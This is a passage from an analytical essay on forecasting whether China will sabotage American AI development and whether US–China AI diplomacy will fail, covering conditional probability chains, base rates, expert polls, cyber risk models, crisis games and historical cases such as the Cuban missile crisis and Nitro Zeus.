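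The steps also have no deadline. The fear step concerns what China would expect if the United States developed superintelligence alone, and Chinese leaders could hold that view for decades while no American company came close. China would have little reason to attack until one did. So the 60% for the delay must include an unstated chance that the United States gets close enough to provoke an attack. If that chance were 75%, the probability of a successful attack once the United States got close would have to be 80%, because 75% × 80% = 60%. Two analysts could agree about the 80% but disagree about American progress, and Delaney's chain has no separate step for that disagreement. His 42% also isn't comparable with another forecaster's probability of sabotage by the end of 2028, because his has no end date.

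The reader who gave 90% for the fear step used the same three headings as Delaney for different events, so their products do not estimate the same event. The reader's figures were 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%, more than twice Delaney's 25%. The 95% was for China pursuing the milder kinds of attack, with no minimum delay. The reader's remaining doubt, mostly about whether sabotage would slow the United States much, went into the 70%. As for the American response, the reader expected the two countries to go on sabotaging each other quietly for a few years, with little mutual commitment to slow down. Much of the 60% therefore covers sabotage without an agreement, whereas Delaney's 25% covers only sabotage followed by an American retreat.

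### Routes that the chain leaves out

A product of conditional probabilities covers one route to an outcome. To find the overall probability of a delay, a forecaster has to add the futures in which China has no such fear but attacks anyway:

P(delay) = P(fear) × P(delay given fear) + P(no fear) × P(delay given no fear)

The first product, 42%, comes from Delaney's figures, but he doesn't estimate how likely a delay would be without fear. If that probability were 20%, a figure invented here for illustration, the second product would be 30% × 20% = 6%, and the overall probability of a delay would be 42% + 6% = 48%.

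Several things could happen in those extra futures. The reader who gave 90% argued that China's habit of keeping strategic parity is probably reason enough for it to want to weaken American AI projects, even if it does not believe in American world domination. Delaney mentions that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. He also suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because it has no other way to compete in AI. A Russian attack would not count as Chinese sabotage, but it would still delay American AI, and it could be recorded as Chinese if investigators blamed the wrong country.

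Routes can overlap, so forecasters have to avoid counting the same future twice when they add probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attacks during a war over Taiwan cause a six-month delay. In some of those futures China also fears disempowerment, and Delaney's 42% already includes them. If they make up 7 of the 10 points, the war adds only 3, which brings the total to 45% rather than 52%. Splitting futures by whether China fears disempowerment avoids double counting because every future belongs to exactly one group.

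Delaney's chain also leaves out futures in which the threat of sabotage works and no attack is needed, although his conclusion covers "threats and/or actions." In those futures the MAIM thesis is correct but the delay step is false. They make the thesis more probable than 25% but sabotage less probable, so a forecaster cannot use a high estimate of one as evidence for the other.

Carlsmith acknowledges the same limitation in his own chain. The kind of catastrophe he was estimating could happen even if some of his premises were false, so he tells readers to treat estimates based on those premises as lower bounds. Delaney's 25% is also a lower bound if a reader takes it as the chance that the MAIM thesis is true and accepts each of the three figures.

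### Whether the premises are independent

Delaney writes that he multiplied his conditional probabilities while "taking these three premises as largely independent." If his figures are conditional, he does not need this assumption. The 60% for the delay is then its probability given the fear, and the 60% for the retreat is its probability given both earlier steps, so he can multiply them however strongly the steps are connected. If he instead estimated each step separately, the assumption matters a great deal, and it is probably false. Delaney himself notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response.

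An example with invented figures shows how large the error could be when the steps share a cause. There are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI progress is so dramatic that both governments take superintelligence seriously, and each of the three steps has a probability of 90%. In the other, progress is slower, officials are skeptical, and the steps have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 30%. Within each world, the steps are independent.

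| | Fear | Delay | Retreat | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic progress | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| Slower progress | 50% | 30% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Average of the two worlds | 70% | 60% | 60% | 38.7% |

If an analyst does not know which world she is in and estimates each step separately, she gets Delaney's figures of 70%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying them gives 25.2%. The right answer is the average of the two worlds' probabilities, 72.9% and 4.5%. That average is 38.7%, about 1.5 times the product she calculated.

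She goes wrong because she does not learn anything as she moves along the chain. When China turns out to be afraid, this is evidence for dramatic progress, and the probability of that world rises from 50% to about 64%. The delay then has a probability of 64% × 90% + 36% × 30%, or about 69%. If the delay happens, the probability of dramatic progress rises again, to about 84%, and the probability of a retreat becomes about 81%. The proper conditional probabilities are therefore roughly 0.70, 0.69 and 0.81, and

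0.70 × 0.69 × 0.81 ≈ 0.39

agrees with the average in the table apart from rounding.

The same correction lowers the probability of sabotage with failed diplomacy from 16.8% to 9.3%. The probability of fear and delay together rises from 42% to 48%, but the United States backs down in most of those cases. The probability of fear, delay and a retreat together is 38.7%, so the probability of a delay without a retreat is 48% − 38.7% = 9.3%. A shared cause therefore does not necessarily make every bad outcome in a scenario more likely. The cause in this example makes sabotage and settlements more likely, but sabotage without a settlement less likely. Other shared causes might have the opposite effect. Deep hostility between the two governments, for instance, would make attacks more likely and a retreat less likely.

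This doesn't prove that 25% is too low, because Delaney states his second and third premises conditionally and may have done all the updating before he wrote the numbers down. It is also unclear whether the commenter who reached 60% used conditional figures, since the commenter multiplied three numbers and then remarked that the steps were very highly correlated. If the 95% and the 70% were properly conditional, they already accounted for that correlation and needed no adjustment. Otherwise, 60% was wrong by the commenter's own account.

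### When the attacker chooses the moment

Delay and retreat are also connected because China, in deciding whether to attack, will have some idea of how the United States is likely to respond. Political scientists have studied this problem in ordinary military crises. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, James Fearon (2002) reconsiders a dispute over how often a threat to defend another country stops an attack once a crisis has begun. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found that such threats had succeeded in 34 of 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined the same crises and accepted only ten as real tests, with at most two successes.

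Fearon argues that the two pairs of researchers disagreed partly because they counted different crises. Lebow and Stein had excluded many in which the threats were not very credible. But a state that starts a crisis against an opponent it expects to fight tends to want something badly enough to risk war, and threats often fail against a state like that. By keeping the most credible threats, Lebow and Stein had also kept the most determined challengers, so they should have expected a low success rate.

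For Delaney's chain, this means that how the United States would behave in general is a poor guide to how it would behave after China has chosen to attack. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the American government is the kind that would back down after a damaging attack. This figure and those that follow are invented. If a fearful China cannot tell whether the government would back down, and causes the six-month delay 60% of the time either way, the probability of a retreat given the delay is 60%, as in Delaney's forecast.

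Now suppose China is good at predicting Washington's response and attacks mostly when it expects to win. It causes the delay 80% of the time if the US government would back down and 30% of the time if it would not. The overall chance of a delay given fear is still 60% × 80% + 40% × 30% = 60%, but the probability of a retreat given the delay is now 48/60, or 80%. The probability of all three of Delaney's steps therefore rises from 25.2% to 33.6%.

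The dependence could also run in the opposite direction. A government that would give in after an attack may well give in to a threat, or make a deal before one is needed. China then has less need to attack it, and the attacks fall mainly on governments that have already refused to compromise. If the chance of a delay is 50% against a government that would yield and 75% against one that would not, the overall chance of a delay given fear is still 60%, but the United States retreats after only half of the delays. The probability of all three steps is then 21%. The probability of a delay without a retreat is also 21%, compared with 8.4% when China attacks the governments it expects to yield.

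A forecaster who gives 60% for the delay and 60% for the retreat could believe any of these stories. To choose between them, she has to explain why China would attack at that point, and her conditional probability of a retreat should account for that reason.

### Checking a chain by reversing it

The chain rule works in any order, so forecasters can use it to check their numbers. For two events,

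P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Take an analyst who has written down three figures, invented here: an 80% chance that talks fail by the end of a certain period, a 35% chance of sabotage during the period if they fail, and a 40% overall chance of sabotage. The probability of both is 80% × 35% = 28%. The probability that talks fail given sabotage must therefore be

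28% / 40% = 70%

This is below the 80% she started with, so her figures imply that news of China sabotaging American AI should make her more optimistic about the talks. But she believes sabotage would wreck them, and would have said 90% if asked.

The contradiction is clearer in the futures where talks succeed. These have a total probability of 20% and must contain the remaining 12 percentage points of sabotage, so sabotage would have a probability of 60% when talks succeed and 35% when they fail. Few people would accept that result, yet none of the three original figures looks odd by itself. The mistake can be caught quickly because an overall probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones. If successful talks make sabotage less likely, the overall figure must be lower than the 35% for failed talks, but it was set at 40%.

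The arithmetic does not show which number is wrong. Suppose the analyst is confident that talks have an 80% chance of failing overall and a 90% chance of failing given sabotage. She could keep her overall 40% chance of sabotage and raise the chance of sabotage given failed talks from 35% to 45%, which leaves a 20% chance of sabotage if talks succeed. Or she could keep the 35% and lower the overall chance of sabotage to about 31%, which leaves about a 16% chance if talks succeed. Both sets of numbers are consistent, but they put the overall risk of sabotage at different levels, and she has to go back to her reasons to choose between them.

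A forecaster who doesn't resolve the contradiction can lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if talks fail and China commits sabotage. Multiplying the chance that talks fail (80%) by the chance of sabotage if they do (35%) makes the ticket worth 28 cents. Multiplying the chance of sabotage (40%) by the chance that talks fail if it occurs (90%) makes it worth 36 cents. A trader could use bets at the forecaster's own odds to buy the ticket for 28 cents, sell it back for 36, and keep the difference.

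Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built tests on this idea. They asked AI language models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting at those probabilities. Their ten tests include the chain rule for two events and for three, and the rule that an overall probability is a weighted average of conditional ones. They also asked the models questions whose answers were already known, most of them about events in the summer of 2024. Models that did better on the consistency tests tended to be more accurate, and for some tests, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9.

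The forecasters tested were AI systems answering questions a few months ahead, so the result may not carry over to human experts judging a crisis years away. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to reduce inconsistencies a bettor could exploit. The adjustments made it more consistent on the tests they targeted, but did not make its forecasts more accurate.

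## Where the individual probabilities come from

Probabilities can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong, so each needs its own evidence. For Chinese sabotage and failed diplomacy, the evidence comes from past frequencies, polls of experts, models of what an attack would achieve, and crisis games. All of these leave gaps, which forecasters fill with their own judgment.

### Counting past cases

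A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in a chosen class of past cases. Suppose a forecaster finds no Chinese cyber operation in the past 20 years that meets her definition of sabotage. She should not conclude that the probability is zero, because an event with a 3% chance each year has better than even odds of not happening in 20 years. She can instead use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event happened in s of the past n years, the rule gives a probability for next year of

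(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no events in 20 years, this is 1/22, or about 4.5%. For a three-year forecast she also needs the chain rule. The first year stays quiet with a probability of 21/22. If it does, she has 21 quiet years behind her, so the probability for the second year is 22/23, and by the same reasoning the probability for the third is 23/24. The probability that all three stay quiet is

21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 = 21/24

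so the probability of at least one attack is 3/24, or 12.5%.

Part of that 12.5% comes from the rule rather than the history. With no history at all, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of an attack in the first year, which hardly anyone would believe. A common alternative, (s + ½) / (n + 1), starts with more weight on very low and very high rates and gives 6.7% for the same three years. Twenty years without an event is too short a record to settle which starting point is right.

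The choice of class matters even more. The records in this table are illustrative and do not come from a database.

| Class of cases | Illustrative record | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese cyber sabotage of American AI, since AI became a strategic prize | None in 4 years | 37.5% |
| Chinese cyber sabotage of any American technology industry | None in 20 years | 12.5% |
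| Chinese sabotage of American industry by any means | None in 40 years | 6.8% |
| Cyber sabotage by any state of any rival's strategic technology program | In 1 of 20 years | 24% |

The reference class that fits the question best gives the highest probability only because it has the shortest history. The 24% allows for one event like Stuxnet, but it is the chance that any state attacks any rival. To estimate the chance that China attacks the United States, the forecaster has to decide what share of such attacks would be Chinese operations against American AI. If she decides on a quarter, her estimate is about 6%, but that share is her own judgment because no count of past cases supplies it.

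Laplace's rule can give poor estimates when the history is short, as it is for AI diplomacy. American and Chinese officials began talking about AI risks in 2024 and had not agreed on verified limits by the end of 2026. After three years without an agreement, the rule gives a 3/7 chance, or 43%, of reaching one in the next three years, though few people who follow the talks would put it anywhere near that high.

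Base rates also fail when conditions change. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, reviews a dataset of 17 major worm attacks. Worms are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. Thirteen of the attacks took place between 1999 and 2004. A forecaster who projected that rate forward would have expected about two a year, but the dataset has only four in the following 19 years. Halstead and Righetti think the decline is real, because software companies, especially Microsoft, strengthened their defenses in response to the early attacks.

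AI could raise or lower the rate of sabotage, because it may help attackers or defenders. A race to superintelligence would also give China a motive that it lacked for most of the past 20 years. Past rates are therefore a less reliable guide, whichever reference class the forecaster chooses. The cases that resemble an AI race cover very few years, and the classes with a long record consist mostly of cases where much less was at stake. The record is also incomplete, because it would not include a state corrupting a training run undetected.

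Forecasting platforms offer a partial check. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in 19 large economies. The question was open from December 2025 to July 2026. An attack by any state counted, and a two-hour outage could be enough. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and no qualifying attack happened. The question covered far more attackers and targets than Chinese sabotage of American AI, but it also required substantial use of AI and a credible attribution. Half a year without a case is modest evidence that such events are rare. The 4% can't be scaled up to a yearly rate because it was the last estimate before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for an attack.

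### From workshop polls to scenario steps

When there is little historical evidence, forecasters ask experts. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), the security supplement to *AI 2027*, is a good example because it publishes both the poll results and the steps based on them. It draws on two polls from AI security workshops. The first, in November 2024, had 27 responses. The second, in January 2025, had about ten participants, who gave probabilities for more specific events.

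Several of the questions refer to SL5, the highest of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A project at that level can withstand a top-priority operation costing up to a billion dollars by one of the world's most capable states.

| Question to the smaller group | Answer | What Dean's forecast has |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals leading American model weights in 2027, will Washington find out in under a month? | 46.9% | It finds out within four weeks |
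| If Washington finds out that China stole a model that is very good at hacking, will it urgently raise security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | The increase takes about 12 months |
| Will the Stargate data center, or one of similar size, reach SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | The leading American project reaches it around the end of 2027 |
| Would 200 top researchers on an American government project include at least one foreign spy or coerced person? | 51.0% | One spy stays in place until August 2027 |

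Dean raised the 46.9% slightly because the government in his scenario is already watching AI closely. This made discovery within four weeks the more likely outcome, so it went into the story. If his adjusted figure was 55%, for example, there was still a 45% chance that the theft would go unnoticed for longer, a possibility the story leaves out. Later steps depend on the discovery. The American cyberattacks on DeepCent in *AI 2027* are a response to the theft, so they require the president to know about it.

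Dean converted the 32.8% differently, taking the low probability of success within six months as a reason to assume 12 months. But the same answer is consistent with eight months, three years or never. Participants may have doubted that the government would act, or that anyone could do the work so quickly. The larger poll somewhat supports the second explanation. Only 6 of the 27 respondents agreed that SL5 would take less than six months even if AI security were the government's top defense priority, with more than $100 billion to spend, and 15 disagreed. Assuming 12 months is reasonable if the work is slow but the government is willing, though the extra six months may achieve nothing if it is unwilling.

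Multiplying the two answers gives a chance of about 15% (46.9% × 32.8%) that, given a theft, Washington finds out within a month and then reaches SL5 within six months. This assumes that the strength of the response does not depend on how quickly the theft came to light. The polls give no probability for the branch in the story, where hardening takes 12 months.

In the larger poll, 21 of 27 respondents (78%) agreed that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights" from an American company before 2030. The 78% measures how many respondents agreed, not how confident each of them was, so it is not the probability of a theft. With the same 78% agreeing, the average probability would be 49% if the 21 who agreed had put it at 55% and the other six at 30%, but 84% if the 21 had put it at 95% and the other six at 45%.

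One weakness of polls like these is that a few people at an AI security workshop do not represent security experts in general. Another is the range of subjects covered. Participants were mostly judging whether defenses would hold and how the US government would react, which security professionals know something about, but none of the questions Dean reports covered whether China would choose to sabotage American AI or whether the two governments would reach an agreement.

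### The slowdown table

One question in the smaller poll concerned sabotage, but it assumed that the United States and China were already in a cyberwar against each other's AI development. It asked how much better at hacking American AI would have to be for the United States to gain an extra month's lead within three months. Hacking ability was measured by how long the fastest human team would need to solve the problems an AI could handle. If Chinese AI could handle one-day problems, the group estimated that American AI would need to handle problems of about 23 days. Dean took this to mean that an advantage of roughly 10 to 50 times would produce a slowdown of about a third. In his projections, the American advantage is 4 times in August 2027 and 50 times in December, and the slowdowns grow with it.

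| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese progress lost to American sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| American progress lost to Chinese sabotage | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

These percentages measure the effect of sabotage, not the chance that China attempts it. Dean assumes an attempt because he expects both countries to make sabotage a priority as the race intensifies. An analyst who saw only a 20% chance of a Chinese campaign could still accept his estimate that one would cost 5% of American progress, and her expected loss would then be 1%.

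The poll doesn't directly support the American row, because participants judged only what American hackers could do to China. Dean reasons that American data centers are scattered and at first poorly protected, but that China's AI is so much worse at hacking that it can't take full advantage.

A 5% loss is small by the standards of most sabotage questions. A project that loses 5% of its progress for a whole year falls about 18 days behind. If a question requires a three-month delay, a forecaster who trusted Dean's figures would confidently answer no, even though she thought it nearly certain that China was attacking. Dean also tentatively expects defenders to gain the advantage during 2028, which would make a longer delay even less likely.

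One of Dean's footnotes has a worked example that contradicts the table. It concerns the AI research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI makes research. According to the footnote, Chinese sabotage held the American multiplier to 25 in August 2027, when it would otherwise have been 27.78. That is a slowdown of 10%, but the table gives 3% for American progress in that month. The table's figure for Chinese progress is 10%, so the percentage in the example probably came from the wrong row. With the correct 3%, the multiplier without sabotage would have been 25/0.97, or about 25.8. The error has little effect on the story, but a reader who relied on the footnote would think Chinese sabotage more than three times as damaging as the table implies.

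### What Beijing would gain

To estimate how likely China is to attack in the first place, a forecaster can try to work out what Chinese leaders would gain and lose. An attack could bring retaliation, and it would use up access that Chinese intelligence might prefer to keep for spying. Halstead and Righetti list this loss of access among the reasons states seldom release destructive worms, and note that states customarily tolerate espionage but not destructive attacks. They also mention the risk that a worm spreads back to the country that launched it, though this risk is much smaller in an operation against one company.

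China's gain from an attack depends on how long it would delay the United States compared with the American lead. A six-month delay would put China ahead if it were three months behind, but would only narrow a two-year gap.

A simple model with invented figures shows what limits the delay, even in the extreme case of a physical attack. Suppose American companies' stock of AI chips doubles every year. An attack destroys 90% of the chips but does not interrupt new deliveries. If the stock before the attack was 1, the companies had planned to have 2^t after t years, and they will now have

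2^t − 0.9

They reach a stock of 2 after 1.54 years instead of the planned one year, a delay of about six months. They reach a stock of 4 only three and a half months late, because deliveries grow each year and the lost chips become a smaller share of the total.

Attacking the chip factories would do more. If the attack also halved all later deliveries, the companies would reach a stock of 2 about 15 months late and a stock of 4 about 14 months late. But factories matter most while the companies still have few chips, when Chinese leaders would have the least evidence that superintelligence was close. By the time the danger was clear, the United States might already be running most of the chips it needed.

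The victim can also respond. Suppose the leading American project, China's main competitor, had been using 20% of the country's AI chips, with the rest serving customers and other companies. If an attack destroyed 75% of all the chips and the government gave the project all the surviving chips, the project would have 25% of the original stock, and so more computing power than before the attack.

Most cyberattacks don't destroy chips, so they would usually achieve less than this. A company whose machines are down for two weeks loses about two weeks of work. Corrupting a training run could delay the company longer, since it might have to repeat months of computation, and it carries less risk of war than bombing a data center. Under the model, a spectacular attack is therefore harder to justify unless the race is very close, and quiet sabotage looks better by comparison.

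It still doesn't produce a probability. The forecaster also has to judge how Chinese leaders see their situation and whether they would act on it. Suppose she is 70% confident that an attack would not be worthwhile for China. Leaders make mistakes, so she gives a 5% chance of an attack in that case, and a 50% chance if it would be worthwhile. All three figures are invented. Her probability of an attack is

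70% × 5% + 30% × 50% = 18.5%

Fifteen of those 18.5 points come from the possibility that she has misjudged China's interests. Better information about how the leadership views the race could therefore change her forecast a great deal, while a more precise estimate of the delay would help little if that doubt remained.

### Two models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents more elaborate models of cyberattacks that use AI, one for each of nine scenarios. Lead author Malcolm Murray works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two cover sabotage of critical infrastructure, but none covers sabotage of an AI company. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per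 year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

Murray and colleagues estimate the probability of success by dividing an attack into stages. Experts judge how likely the attacker is to succeed at each stage, given success at the previous stage and AI's score on a standard hacking test. The score represents AI capability, which makes several stages easier at once as it increases. Fixing the score therefore removes some of the error that forecasters make when they estimate connected stages separately.

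The experts need to consider only the previous stage, on the reasoning that an attack fails if any stage fails. This shortcut is safe if an attacker must get through all the earlier stages to reach the next one. But in a chain of political events, a later event can happen without the earlier ones. Talks can collapse whether or not China has stolen an American model, so a forecaster estimating the chance of sabotage after a collapse also needs to know whether the theft happened.

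The team approached 43 human experts, and nine of them worked on one of the models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again. The full exercise called for about 50 estimates from each person, each with a range and a rationale, so repeating it nine times would have been very slow. For the other scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

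Where Murray and colleagues could compare the two methods, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. This is a problem for adapting the method to China, where there is one attacker and the main uncertainty is the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

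Halstead and Righetti's model of worm attacks has three parts: capability, willingness and damage. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker of a given type would launch a data-destroying worm within a year if it were able to. This separates the probability of a decision to attack from the chance of success. Halstead and Righetti estimated willingness themselves and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

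Halstead and Righetti put willingness at 3% for the world's most capable states, a group of about five that includes China, Russia and the United States. The median superforecaster gave 5% and the median expert 35%. Using the experts' median instead of 3% would make the final probability nearly twelve times as high. Only four experts answered in that round, so a single different answer could have changed their median substantially.

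None of these figures measures China's willingness to sabotage American AI. They cover any of five states and any target, so they are too high for China alone. But they could also understate its willingness, because a worm does indiscriminate damage, and a government that would never release one might still corrupt a rival company's data. The gap between 3% and 35% is more useful as a warning that informed people can disagree widely about a government's intentions.

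Halstead and Righetti also asked explicitly conditional questions. Participants supposed that a study at the end of 2025 had found AI good enough to help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the rare and powerful attack code that such worms need. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion in damage during 2026 then roughly tripled. Specifying a precise finding is far better than asking about a world with "advanced AI." But participants were still estimating what they would expect on learning of the finding, and they might reasonably have inferred other things from it, such as better AI for defenders.

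Participants also estimated the overall risk directly, without going through the separate parts of the model. A large difference between these estimates and the model's result would suggest that the model had left something out. The authors, the experts and the superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the overall risk but disagreed sharply about the willingness of states, so agreement on a total does not show that people accept the same steps.

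Such surveys can also go out of date quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level of skill in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. The survey's last answers came in January 2026. Later that year Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model so much better at writing attack code that Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

In a forecast of Chinese sabotage, the SaferAI approach is better suited to estimating whether an attack would succeed once launched, because technical experts can examine each stage. The GovAI approach is useful for the decision to attack, which is the subject of most of the disagreement, because it requires the forecaster to give that decision a separate probability.

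### Games and judgment

Crisis games are a way to study decisions that have never been made. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the American president's most senior security advisers, and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Rich Girven of RAND listed another scenario in the series, Cyber Surprise, among the subjects of later reports.

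RAND chooses the crisis before the game starts, so even four hundred runs of a game that opened with a Chinese cyberattack would provide no evidence about how likely such an attack is. They could show how people respond to one, which is relevant to a step such as Delaney's American retreat.

The evidence for that step would still be thin. Suppose all four teams in such a game recommended retaliation. Laplace's rule would give a probability of 5/6, or 83%, that a fifth team would do the same, but only if its players were similar and read the same briefing. Slightly different facts in the briefing, such as doubt about who was responsible, might produce a different result, and repeating the game with the original briefing would not show this. The players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. A real committee would only advise the president, who could ignore it.

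Players with relevant experience help with some of these problems. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a tabletop exercise on July 21, 2026, with members of two committees of the House of Representatives. Members of Congress know more than most researchers about the political pressure that follows an attack, though they would not be the ones to order a response. Beijing's decisions are harder to represent. Whether an American specialist or a computer program trained on Chinese military writings plays the Chinese side, the moves depend on somebody's theory of how Chinese leaders think. If the Chinese side attacks in nine games out of ten, that may only show that the designers expected it to.

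Games are more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. If experienced players keep choosing an option that a forecaster gave 1%, she has good reason to reconsider that estimate. Players may also notice a route that her chain leaves out, or ask for information that a real government would not have. These discoveries can change a forecast considerably, but she should not treat how often something happens in games as its probability.

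Forecasters have to assign probabilities to things that no count, poll, model or game can settle. The AI Futures Project gives a probability of 5–20% to the deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* or something like it. People who recommend a plan have a reason to overrate its chances, but even the top of this range implies an 80% chance that the plan fails. The phrase "something like it" is also open to interpretation, since one reader might count only a verified delay of superintelligence and another might accept a looser pact between the two governments.

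If success means a deal of that kind, the range implies an 80–95% chance that diplomacy fails. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 30% chance of committing sabotage if there is no such deal. The probability of both failed diplomacy and sabotage is then between 24% and 28.5%, so the width of the range makes little difference to a forecast of sabotage. It matters much more to an official deciding whether to spend several years working for the deal, because the chance of success could be as low as 5% or as high as 20%.

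We can examine such a judgment by asking what would have to be true for it to be right. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an American president offers the deal, a 50% chance that China accepts it in principle, and a 50% chance that the two governments then agree on how to verify it. Multiplying these figures, which are invented too, gives 10%, well inside the range. If the chance of an offer were only 5%, the product would fall to just over 1%.

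## Secret plans that may already exist

Counts, polls, models and games rely on what outsiders can observe or imagine. But a government may already have a contingency plan, written years in advance for use only if a specified situation arises. A forecaster who reasons from one public event to the next can easily miss such a plan. If talks on AI collapse in 2028, for example, Chinese leaders may use a plan their officers wrote in 2025 rather than meet the next morning to work out a response, as the forecaster might expect.

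The argument for taking such plans into account has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States prepare in secret for situations that they hope to avoid.
2. Preparation shortens the delay between a decision and an act, and it gives leaders options that they would otherwise lack.
3. The probability of sabotage given failed talks should therefore be higher than visible events suggest.

There is good historical evidence for both premises, but the conclusion needs more than they provide.

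### Missiles already on the island

On September 19, 1962, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which concluded that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. Moscow could gain a considerable military advantage by basing medium-range nuclear missiles there, but the agencies thought this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date." A CIA cable from the previous day, *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, summarized their judgment that such a deployment was "unlikely."

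The Soviet leadership had approved the deployment more than three months earlier. In *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (1962), Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky and Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, proposed on May 24 sending 40 launchers, 60 missiles and about 44,000 military personnel. The leadership agreed the same day, subject to Castro's consent, and gave final approval on June 10. A report by the commander of the 51st Missile Division (1962) records that a ship with six missiles reached Cuba on September 9 and another with eight on September 16. So 14 missiles, perhaps including some for training, were on the island when the American agencies judged their arrival unlikely.

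Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA board responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His analysts had no evidence that Moscow had decided to send missiles or that any were on their way, so they relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed those leaders knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed the reports and found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought that at most two or three of them should have made anyone reconsider, and those arrived too late for the estimate.

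Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, objects that the analysts never tested their assumption about what Soviet leaders understood. The analysts expected the risk of American intervention to deter Moscow, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev calculated that operational missiles would prevent an intervention. CIA director John McCone had told senior officials on August 10 that he thought the Soviets would take the risk.

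The analysts considered the possibility of missiles, but they went wrong by treating the Soviet Union's past behavior as a guide to a decision it had already made in secret. Kent's defense still has some force. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so one miss doesn't show that a probability was wrong.

The case supports the second premise more clearly. The first missile regiment was ready for combat on October 20, 132 days after the final approval. An analyst who knew on September 19 how long the work would take, but assumed Moscow had not yet begun, would have expected no working missiles until late January 1963. The regiment was ready 31 days after September 19. A head start like this can change the answer to a forecast question with a deadline. If sabotage takes nine months to prepare and the question closes six months after talks fail, only a government that started at least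 three months before the talks failed can act in time.

### Plans for the failure of talks

Nitro Zeus, an American plan for a cyberattack on Iran, is a closer match to the forecasts about AI because it was tied to a negotiation. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) reports that the United States developed it early in Barack Obama's presidency to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and important parts of its power grid. International Business Times' *US reportedly planned cyberattack on Iran's air defences and power grid* traces the plan to the Bush administration and says that in 2009 and 2010 Obama asked General John Allen for a detailed military plan in case diplomacy failed. At its height, the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel, according to a passage quoted in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath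 of a Planned Cyberattack* (Lin, 2016). The government put the plan on hold after the 2015 nuclear deal, and the public learned of it in February 2016.

The account comes from a documentary film and interviews with officials. If it is accurate, anyone who forecast the American response to a breakdown of the Iran talks in 2012 was unaware of years of preparation for that situation.

The probability of an attack depends on the plan's exact trigger. The headline of Reuters' *U.S. planned major cyber attack on Iran if diplomacy failed* (2016) gives one condition, but Mazetti and Sanger describe two, failed diplomacy and a military conflict resulting from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that failed talks would have led to a conflict 30% of the time and that the president would have used the plan in 80% of those conflicts. The probability of the attack given failed talks is then 24%, but an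 analyst who knew only the headline might have said 80%. Because the talks succeeded, nobody knows whether Obama would have given the order.

The main evidence of Chinese preparation is Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that this group of Chinese state hackers had kept access to some networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations for at least five years. The agencies interpreted this as preparation to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or conflict, partly because the victims were unlikely targets for ordinary spying. American intelligence agencies repeated that interpretation in their March 2025 annual threat assessment. Beijing denies involvement. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center has attributed the intrusions to a criminal ransomware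 group and accused Washington of inventing the link to China.

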